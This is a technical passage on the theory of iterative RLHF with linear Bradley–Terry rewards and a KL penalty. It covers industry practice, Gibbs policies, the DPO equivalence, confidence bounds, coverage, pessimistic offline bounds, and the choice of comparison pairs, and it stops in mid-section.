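# Theory of iterative batch-online RLHF with linear rewards and a KL penalty

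## The training loop and its mathematical model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fitting a language model to people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers that the model has written, a statistical procedure converts their choices into a numerical reward, and further training shifts the model toward answers with a high reward. In the iterative form, the improved model then writes new answers, people compare those, and the developers fit the reward and the model again. Since 2023 theorists have studied what one can prove about this cycle, such as how many comparisons it needs and which two answers people should compare.

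### Retraining in rounds

The training loop was used in practice before it was modelled mathematically. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with models that offered two replies at each turn, and recorded which reply the worker chose. They trained a preference model on these choices, then trained a new chat model to score highly on it. Next, they had crowdworkers chat with the new model, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both models. They repeated this for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week, and collected 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness in addition to 96,000 from earlier models.

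They iterated because the preference model became less reliable at high scores, where it had few training examples, and a model trained to score highly produces replies in that range. To test the idea, they trained two chat models on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial model. The other drew equally on the initial model, a best-of-several sampling scheme, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Dataset size and training settings cannot explain this preference, but only a third of the mixed dataset came from the weekly rounds, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of iteration.

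Meta worked to the same weekly schedule on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's own annotators, about 1.5 million more from open datasets, and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. For variety, the two responses in each comparison came from different model variants at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Meta gave a reason similar to Anthropic's for collecting fresh data, which was that a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses unlike those it has seen. The team therefore gathered comparisons on the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. For the multimodal models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared outputs from a pool of recent models that Meta refreshed every week.

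Human labels are expensive, so researchers outside the large companies often replace the human annotator with a model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues did this in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) to make the loop affordable for open-source projects. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large "gold" reward model as the annotator. The theory applies either way, as long as the labels follow the assumed preference model.

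In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) modelled the practice mathematically and analysed an algorithm they named Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback. Most later papers keep the main parts of their setup.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

A prompt $x$ comes from a fixed distribution $d_0$. A response $a$ is a complete text, and a policy $\pi$ is a language model that assigns each response a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ given the prompt. The theory treats the whole response as one action rather than a sequence of word choices, so the problem is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and gets feedback on that action. The loop starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers.

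Feedback follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,a)$, which nobody observes, and

$$P(a^1 \text{ beats } a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1) - r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison, and a reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning. Xiong and colleagues place all rewards between 0 and 1, so even the best possible response loses to the worst about 27% of the time.

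Some evidence supports the Bradley–Terry formula. Bai and colleagues compared their preference models' scores with held-out choices and found that models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the choice frequencies very well, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Under heavy optimization, however, as training pushed the chat model toward higher scores, crowdworkers' ratings stopped matching the predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of that failure to the shift in the chat model's responses, which would make it an error in the estimated reward more than in the formula. The formula has another weakness, which is that it assigns all annotators the same reward function. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the formula has to treat that disagreement as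 chance.

The second assumption is that the reward is linear in known features:

$$r^*(x,a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,a) \rangle, \qquad \|\phi(x,a)\| \le 1, \quad \|\theta^*\| \le B.$$

Here $\phi$ maps a prompt and response to $d$ numbers, and the learner knows $\phi$ but not the parameter $\theta^*$. Practical reward models outwardly have this form, because developers put a linear layer on top of a language model, as Dong and colleagues describe. But training also changes the layers underneath, which the theory treats as fixed. The theory also assumes that some $\theta^*$ gives the true reward exactly.

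The bound $B$ enters the results through the curvature constant $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. Where the sigmoid is flat, one response wins nearly always, and the labels reveal little about how large the difference is. Xiong and colleagues use

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}},$$

which is about 0.2 for $B = 1$ and about 0.007 for $B = 5$. Strictly, this is the slope at a difference of $B$, while the two norm bounds alone would allow differences up to $2B$. The gap changes the constant, and for large $B$ changes it a lot, but it leaves the form of the guarantees alone.

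Comparisons can never pin the reward down completely. Adding to $r^*$ any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every difference, and so every preference probability, as it was. In the linear model this means that the data speak only about differences of features, $\phi(x,a^1) - \phi(x,a^2)$. The matrix that records which directions the data have tested is accordingly built from those differences:

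$$\Sigma_D = \lambda I + \sum_{(x,a^1,a^2) \in D} \big(\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)\big)\big(\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)\big)^{\top},$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\lambda$ a small positive number. This is the difference covariance matrix.

### The objective and its maximizer

The learner does not simply maximize reward. It maximizes the regularized value

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r^*(x,a) \;-\; \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

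The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger weight $\eta > 0$ penalizes departures from the reference $\pi_0$ more strongly.

This objective has an explicit maximizer for any reward function $r$. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi_r(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\eta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a} \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\eta}.$$

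Taking logarithms gives $r(x,a) = \eta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$. Putting this expression in place of the reward, for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, r(x,a) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \eta \log Z(x) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second term is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$, called the Gibbs policy of $r$, is the unique maximizer. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the Gibbs policy of the true reward. Adding a function of the prompt to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the policy does not depend on this part of the reward, which comparisons cannot reveal.

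The best policy here is random and gives positive probability to every response that the reference can produce, whereas the best policy in an ordinary bandit problem is deterministic and always picks the highest-reward action. Xiong and colleagues consider the random policy closer to what developers want, since a generative model should stay varied and faithful to its earlier training. They point out that a model that only maximized a "safety reward" would tend to refuse to answer anything.

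The Gibbs policy can depend strongly on $\eta$. Suppose one response has reward 1 and probability 0.1% under the reference, and all others have reward 0. The Gibbs policy raises the probability of the good response to only 0.27% with $\eta = 1$, but to about 96% with $\eta = 0.1$, the value Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

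Success means a small suboptimality, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. From the identity above, with the true reward in place of $r$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

A policy can therefore earn more reward than $\pi^*$ and still have a lower $J$. In the example, always giving the good response lowers $J$ relative to $\pi^*$ by about 0.004 when $\eta = 0.1$ and by about 5.9 when $\eta = 1$.

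The KL penalty is more prominent in the theory than it sometimes is in practice. Bai and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergences they saw were typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Guarantees that depend on a substantial $\eta$ may have little relevance to such training runs.

### The batch protocol

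Xiong and colleagues formalize the loop as $T$ rounds, or batches, of $m$ comparisons each. The learner may begin with an existing dataset $D_{\mathrm{off}}$ or with nothing. In round $t$:

1. The learner computes two sampling policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, from the data it has so far.
2. It draws $m$ prompts from $d_0$. For each prompt it draws one response from $\pi_t^1$ and one from $\pi_t^2$, and asks the annotator which is better.
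3. It adds the $m$ labelled comparisons to its data and moves to round $t+1$.

The two policies stay fixed while a batch is being collected, so the $m$ comparisons in it are independent draws given everything that happened before the batch. Comparisons from different batches are dependent because earlier labels determine which responses the learner shows later, and the proofs must account for this.

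Between batches the learner re-estimates the reward by maximum likelihood. Writing $a^w$ for the winning and $a^l$ for the losing response, it picks the parameter with $\|\theta\| \le B$ that maximizes

$$\ell_D(\theta) = \sum_{(x,a^w,a^l) \in D} \log \sigma\big(\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,a^w) - \phi(x,a^l) \rangle\big).$$

The Gibbs policy of this estimate becomes $\pi_t^1$, which Xiong and colleagues call the main agent. The second policy, the enhancer, is there to make the comparisons informative. At the end, the learner uses a validation set to select the best of the main agent's $T$ policies. Only the main agent's suboptimality is measured, so a poor response from the enhancer uses a label but does not add to the measured suboptimality.

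This description idealizes the loop by assuming that the learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the policy by training. The description also simplifies how the loop uses data. Xiong and colleagues fit the reward to everything collected so far, whereas *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that fits each new policy to the newest batch alone. Both keep the reference at $\pi_0$, although some variants replace it with the latest policy.

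The protocol covers several settings that the literature keeps apart:

- In the offline setting the learner has one fixed dataset and can ask for no further labels.
- In the fully sequential setting $m = 1$, and the learner may change its policies after every single comparison.
- In the batch-online setting $m$ is large and the learner starts with no data.
- In the hybrid setting the learner adds batches to an existing offline dataset. Llama 2 is the model for this one, with its 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

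Bandit theory traditionally studies the sequential setting, which suits language models poorly because updating a large model is expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives this reason for updating rarely and using very large batches. The batch version separates the number of labels, $mT$, from the number of times the developers must retrain and redeploy, $T$; the two are equal when $m = 1$. Sequential analyses often bound regret, the suboptimality summed over all rounds, which makes sense if every response shown to a person matters in itself. For annotation work, the natural target is instead the quality of the final model.

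Papers define "online" differently. Xiong and colleagues call a method online only if it asks for new labels from the true source of preferences during training. They therefore class proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, as offline when it uses a fixed reward model, even though it generates new responses throughout training. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, name PPO as the leading example of an online method. Kim and colleagues concede that batched methods are, strictly speaking, only partially online. The definition based on new labels is the useful one for the theory, because a fixed reward model adds no information about $\theta^*$, however many responses it scores.

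### Direct Preference Optimization as reward fitting

The loop as described has two steps per round, fitting a reward and then finding its Gibbs policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged them. Their method, DPO, starts from the logarithmic form of the Gibbs policy, in which the reward equals $\eta \log(\pi_r/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley–Terry comparison that term cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy alone, and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices means minimizing

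$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,a^w,a^l) \in D} \log \sigma\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(a^w \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer trains the language model directly on this loss, with no separate reward model.

In the linear setting one can see exactly why this gives the same answer. Let the policy class consist of the Gibbs policies of all permitted linear rewards, that is, all $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_0 \exp(\langle\theta,\phi\rangle/\eta)$ with $\|\theta\| \le B$. For such a policy,

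$$\eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l \mid x)} = \langle \theta,\, \phi(x,a^w) - \phi(x,a^l) \rangle,$$

because $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. Hence $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\ell_D(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The parameter that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the DPO loss, and the DPO solution is the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward. If several parameters fit the data equally well, their policies tie in the same way.

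The argument assumes that the policy class matches the reward class and that the optimizer finds the true minimum. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every response positive probability, some policy represents each reward up to a function of the prompt. However, a given network may be unable to express that policy, and training may not find it. The bound on $\theta$ is also needed when some parameter ranks every pair in the data correctly, because scaling that parameter up always lowers the loss, so no finite minimizer exists without the bound. The equivalence concerns only fitting. DPO on uninformative comparisons still produces the Gibbs policy of a poor reward estimate, so choosing the sampling policies remains a separate problem.

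### Notation

The symbols $\eta$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ mean different things in different papers. In this report, $\eta$ multiplies the KL penalty, as it does for Xiong and colleagues and for Dong and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues give the penalty weight $1/\eta$, so their Gibbs policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\eta r)$ and a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. Kim and colleagues call the weight $\gamma$, which Xiong and colleagues use for the curvature constant. The DPO literature, including *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), calls the weight $\beta$, which Xiong and colleagues use for the width of a confidence bound.

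| Quantity | Symbol | In other papers |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight | $\eta$ | $\beta$ in Rafailov and colleagues; $\gamma$ in Kim and colleagues; $1/\eta$ in Zhao and colleagues |
| Curvature constant | $\kappa$ | $\gamma$ in Xiong and colleagues; Kim and colleagues use $\kappa$ for something unrelated |
| Reference policy in the penalty | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in Rafailov and colleagues |
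| Reward parameter and its bound | $\theta$, $B$ | Kim and colleagues divide the parameter by the KL weight and call the bound $R$ |
| Number of batches, batch size | $T$, $m$ | $K$, $n_k$ in Kim and colleagues |
| Difference covariance matrix | $\Sigma_D$ | Xiong and colleagues also use a version with the sum divided by $m$ |

A KL weight of 0.1 is thus $\eta = 0.1$ for Xiong and colleagues but $\eta = 10$ for Zhao and colleagues. If Zhao and colleagues give a sample size proportional to $\eta/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target suboptimality, it is proportional to $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ in the convention used here.

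## How errors in the estimated reward become errors in the policy

In each round, the learner fits a reward to noisy comparisons and then computes the best policy for that reward as if it were correct. The resulting loss in $J$ depends on how accurate the estimated parameter is and how well the comparisons cover the features on which the learned policy differs from the best policy for the true reward.

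### From comparisons to a parameter estimate

For a dataset $D$ of $n$ comparisons, let $z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i^1) - \phi(x_i,a_i^2)$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$, and let $y_i = 1$ if $a_i^1$ wins and $0$ if it loses. The estimate $\hat\theta$ maximizes the log-likelihood $\ell_D$ defined earlier, over all $\theta$ with $\|\theta\|\le B$.

The data may fix $\theta^*$ precisely in one direction and hardly at all in another, so ordinary distance is a poor measure of the error. The theory uses the norm $\|v\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$ with the difference covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$ in place of $\Sigma$:

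$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 = \lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n \langle\hat\theta-\theta^*, z_i\rangle^2 .$$

Apart from the small $\lambda$ term, this is the sum of the squared errors in the reward differences of the compared pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \le \beta, \qquad \beta = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2}+\lambda B^2},$$

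where $C$ is a universal constant. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the bound in essentially this form, and Xiong and colleagues build their analysis on it.

The proof combines a fact about curvature with a fact about noise. The second derivative of $\ell_D$ in a direction $v$ is $-\sum_i \sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\langle v,z_i\rangle^2$. The slope $\sigma'$ is at least $\kappa$, so the log-likelihood bends downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\kappa$ in every direction that the comparisons have tested. The noise enters through the gradient at the true parameter, $g = \sum_i (y_i - \sigma(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle))\,z_i$. Every term of $g$ has mean zero. Measured in the norm of $\Sigma_D^{-1}$, the squared length of $g$ is, with high probability, at most a constant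 times $d+\log(1/\delta)$, because each of the $d$ directions contributes a bounded amount however large $n$ is. Now let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. The likelihood of $\hat\theta$ is at least that of $\theta^*$, and $\|\Delta\|\le 2B$, so

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 \le \|g\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D} + 2\kappa\lambda B^2,$$

and solving this quadratic inequality for $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}$ gives the bound.

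As data accumulate, $\Sigma_D$ grows while the width $\beta$ does not shrink, so the same total error spreads over more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues divide the sum in the matrix by $n$, so their width falls like $1/\sqrt n$. In the batch analysis, Xiong and colleagues divide by the batch size $m$, rescale $\lambda$ to match, and get a width of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(T/\delta))/(\kappa^2 m)+\lambda B^2}$. The $T$ in the logarithm makes the bound hold in all $T$ rounds at once.

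Zhu and colleagues' proof treats the labels as independent given the pairs. This is correct for a dataset collected in advance, but not when the learner pools several rounds, because later pairs depend on earlier labels. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/T$ accounts for the number of rounds but not for this dependence. A martingale inequality handles the dependence because it requires only that each label's noise has mean zero given everything before it. Using this inequality multiplies $d$ by a logarithmic factor and leaves the rates otherwise unchanged.

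### The size of the curvature constant

The slope of the sigmoid is largest, at 0.25, for two equally good responses. If all reward differences lie in $[-1,1]$, the smallest slope is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2+e^{-1}+e} \approx 0.197 .$$

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the slightly smaller value $1/(2e)\approx 0.184$ for the same range. The range must hold for every candidate parameter, not only $\theta^*$, because the proof uses the slope at all points between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. A learner can ensure this by searching only parameters whose reward differences stay within $[-1,1]$.

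The norm bounds alone, as noted earlier, allow reward differences up to $2B$. Zhu and colleagues, too, state their lemma with the slope at $B$ (for features of norm 1), although their proof uses the range up to $2B$. The number of comparisons that the bound requires for a given accuracy grows like $1/\kappa^2$, so the range matters a great deal:

| Largest reward difference | $\kappa$ | $1/\kappa^2$ |
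|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | about 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 490 million |

For $B=5$, reading the constant at $2B$ instead of $B$ raises the required number of comparisons about 21,000-fold.

Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. The proof uses the worst-case slope to bound the curvature but a constant to bound the noise, even though the outcome of a lopsided comparison is also less random. Zhu and colleagues show that for large samples the covariance of the estimate approaches the inverse of the Fisher information. This implies a squared error of at most about $d/\kappa$ instead of $d/\kappa^2$.

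### From the reward to the policy

Let $\hat r = \langle\hat\theta,\phi\rangle$ be the estimated reward and $\hat\pi$ its Gibbs policy. Let $\hat J$ be the regularized value with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. Adding and subtracting $\hat J$ gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

In each of the first two brackets the KL penalties cancel. What remains is the average of $r^*-\hat r$ under $\pi^*$ and the average of $\hat r-r^*$ under $\hat\pi$. For the last bracket, the identity that produced the Gibbs policy says that $\hat J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$, so the bracket equals $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$. Write $\phi(x,\pi)$ for the average feature vector of the responses that $\pi$ gives to $x$. Then

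$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big\langle \hat\theta-\theta^*,\ \phi(x,\hat\pi)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\big\rangle - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Xiong and colleagues prove this in two lemmas, and the same argument works with any policy of the Gibbs form in place of $\pi^*$. The learned policy loses value when the estimate overrates features that are more common in its responses than in the best policy's, while equally large errors in other directions do no harm.

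Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, each with probability 1/2 under the reference policy. The better response has a reward 0.5 higher, but the estimated reward rates the two as equal. With $\eta=0.5$, the best policy gives the better response with probability 0.731, and the learned policy gives it with probability 0.5. The reward-error term is $0.231\times0.5\approx0.116$, the KL term is about 0.055, and the suboptimality is their difference, about 0.060.

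Many bounds drop the KL term, which loosens them only a little here. The suboptimality also equals $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, so the reward-error term is $\eta$ times the sum of the KL divergences between the policies in both directions. When the policies are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so dropping the KL term roughly doubles the bound.

The decomposition is also unaffected by the part of the reward that cannot be learned from comparisons. Suppose $\hat r$ is too high by an amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The average of $b(x)$ over responses is $b(x)$ under either policy, so it cancels in the difference between the two policies' average reward errors. The average reward error of $\hat\pi$ alone would still contain $b(x)$, and no number of comparisons could reduce that part of the error. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results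 of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses the same fact, that adding $b(x)$ to the reward shifts $J$ equally for every policy.

### Tested and untested directions

The reward-error term is an inner product of the parameter error, which the confidence bound controls in the norm of $\Sigma_D$, and a difference of features. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied with $\Sigma_D$ and its inverse, separates the two:

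$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \beta\cdot\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}[\phi(x,\hat\pi)-\phi(x,\pi^*)]\big\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi).$$

The norm $\|v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$ measures how poorly the data cover the direction $v$. Xiong and colleagues interpret it as the largest possible ratio of the error on a new comparison with feature difference $v$ to the error on the existing data.

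Suppose there are two features. The learner has 100 comparisons with a unit difference along the first axis and 4 along the second, and $\lambda=1$. Then

$$\Sigma_D = \begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|e_1\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.10, \qquad \|e_2\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.45 .$$

If the learned policy differs from the best one by a unit step along the second axis, the guarantee is four and a half times weaker than for a unit step along the first. For a unit step halfway between the axes, the norm is 0.32, and most of it comes from the poorly tested feature. Another 100 comparisons along the first axis would lower the norm there from 0.10 to 0.07 and leave the norm along the second axis at 0.45. A single additional comparison along the second axis would lower that norm to 0.41.

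The guarantee is conservative. With $C=1$, $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.197$, the width $\beta$ is about 11.4. The bound on the reward error is then 1.1 for a unit step along the first axis and 5.1 along the second, even though no reward difference exceeds 1. To reduce the bound along one axis to 0.1, the learner would need about 13,000 comparisons along that axis. For responses of nearly equal quality, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of only 0.2 along the first axis after 100 comparisons. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing directions and seeing how error scales with data than for setting an annotation budget.

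The Cauchy–Schwarz step also fails to account for the fact that $\hat\pi$ approaches $\pi^*$ as the reward estimate improves. Analyses that use this fact obtain bounds in the squared reward error.

### What a fixed dataset leaves uncontrolled

With a dataset collected in advance, we can control the width $\beta$ but not the norm of the feature difference. This norm depends on where $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ put their probability, and its general upper bound is $2/\sqrt\lambda$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. Optimization makes the problem worse because the Gibbs policy moves toward responses with high estimated reward, and the largest overestimates tend to occur in directions that the data barely cover.

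In the linear model, the main obstacle is missing coverage. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to statistical dependence, since $\hat r$ and $\hat\pi$ come from the same data, but the confidence bound limits the error in all directions at once, including directions that the learner selects after seeing the labels. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) relies on this when it applies the bound to data-dependent policies.

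Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which adding more data of the same kind does not bring the expected loss to zero. Four responses have true rewards $-0.9$, $-1$, $0$ and $0.1$. The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons between the first two responses and one comparison between the second and the third. With probability 27%, the annotator prefers the second response to the third, although its reward is lower by 1. Maximum likelihood then assigns a positive weight to a feature that only the first two responses have. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward chooses one of these two and loses at least 1 relative to the best response. They prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

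Their policy is deterministic and has no KL penalty. Adding the penalty makes the failure less severe but does not prevent it. For large $n$, $\eta=1$ and a uniform reference, the Gibbs policy in the same example still loses about 0.6 in $J$ whenever the single comparison favors the worse option.

The KL penalty provides some coverage if the data come from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot give a response more than $e^{1/\eta}$ times its reference probability. This factor is 2.7 for $\eta=1$ but about 22,000 for $\eta=0.1$, so the coverage guarantee is weak at $\eta=0.1$, the KL weight Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments.

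Linearity helps more, because comparisons between some responses carry information about others with similar features. The data therefore need to cover only the relevant feature directions, not every response. Xiong and colleagues show that without such structure, the DPO loss leaves the policy arbitrary on responses that the data-collecting policy never produces, even with infinitely many comparisons.

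### The pessimistic bound as a baseline

The standard remedy for a fixed dataset is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of a policy according to how uncertain that value is. Zhu and colleagues introduced it for comparisons with a linear reward, and Xiong and colleagues added the KL penalty. The learner chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\langle\hat\theta,\phi(x,\pi)\rangle - \beta\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

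where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the difference covariance matrix of the offline data and $\nu$ is a fixed reference vector, for instance the average features of $\pi_0$. Theorem 1 of Xiong and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every policy $\pi$ in the class,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le 2\beta\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}} .$$

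The right-hand side does not depend on the features of $\hat\pi$. The reward error of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\beta$ times its uncertainty, and the algorithm has already subtracted that amount, so only the uncertainty of the comparison policy $\pi$ remains. When $\pi=\pi^*$, the data only need to cover the best policy. When $\pi=\pi_0$ and $\nu$ equals the average features of $\pi_0$, the right-hand side is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the starting model in terms of $J$, however poor the data.

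The vector $\nu$ is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate, and the uncertainty of $(1,1)$ by itself stays above $1/\sqrt\lambda$ for any $n$. Subtracting $\nu=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$, whose uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$.

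Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that subtracts $\beta\|\phi(x,a)-\nu\|_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}$ from the reward of each response and then uses the resulting Gibbs policy. Its bound is weaker because it averages the uncertainties of individual responses, while the first version uses the uncertainty of the average feature vector. But developers can pass the lowered reward to a standard algorithm such as PPO.

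If the offline data cover $\pi^*$ well, the norm falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and the first version needs on the order of $d/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons for suboptimality $\epsilon$, times a factor for coverage. For plain reward without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The regularized objective allows a faster rate. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pessimistic algorithm needs a sample size proportional to $1/(\eta\epsilon)$, again assuming coverage only of the optimal policy. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring the other factors, $1/(\eta\epsilon)$ is 1,000, while $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000. The paper's main theorems assume that the learner observes numerical rewards, and an appendix extends the analysis to pairwise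 comparisons.

The faster rate still requires coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that, for $\eta$ below about 0.36 and data drawn from $\pi_0$, any offline algorithm needs in the worst case a number of samples proportional to the largest ratio $\pi^*(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$. A learner with a fixed dataset can avoid directions the data have not tested, but it cannot find out whether better responses lie there.

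## Choosing the second response in each comparison

A learner that can collect new labels can test directions in feature space that a fixed dataset leaves uncertain. Each label gives information about the reward only along the feature difference between the two responses shown, so the choice of pair determines what the learner can find out. Xiong and colleagues draw the first response from the best policy so far and the second from a policy chosen to make the comparison informative. Other researchers add an exploration incentive to the training loss or randomize the reward estimate.

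### The main agent and the enhancer

The online version of Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF) follows the batch protocol described earlier. Let $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,m}$ be the prompts of round $t$, $\theta_t$ the current maximum-likelihood estimate and $\Pi$ the class of Gibbs policies with linear rewards. The main agent $\pi_t^1$ is the Gibbs policy of $\theta_t$, with no bonus for uncertainty. Only the main agent's suboptimality counts, so the learner can choose the enhancer $\pi_t^2$ freely. The algorithm has two options for this choice.

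Under Option I the enhancer is a fixed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually $\pi_0$. This option suits a learner who already has diverse offline data. To see what those data must supply, split the feature difference that determines the main agent's loss:

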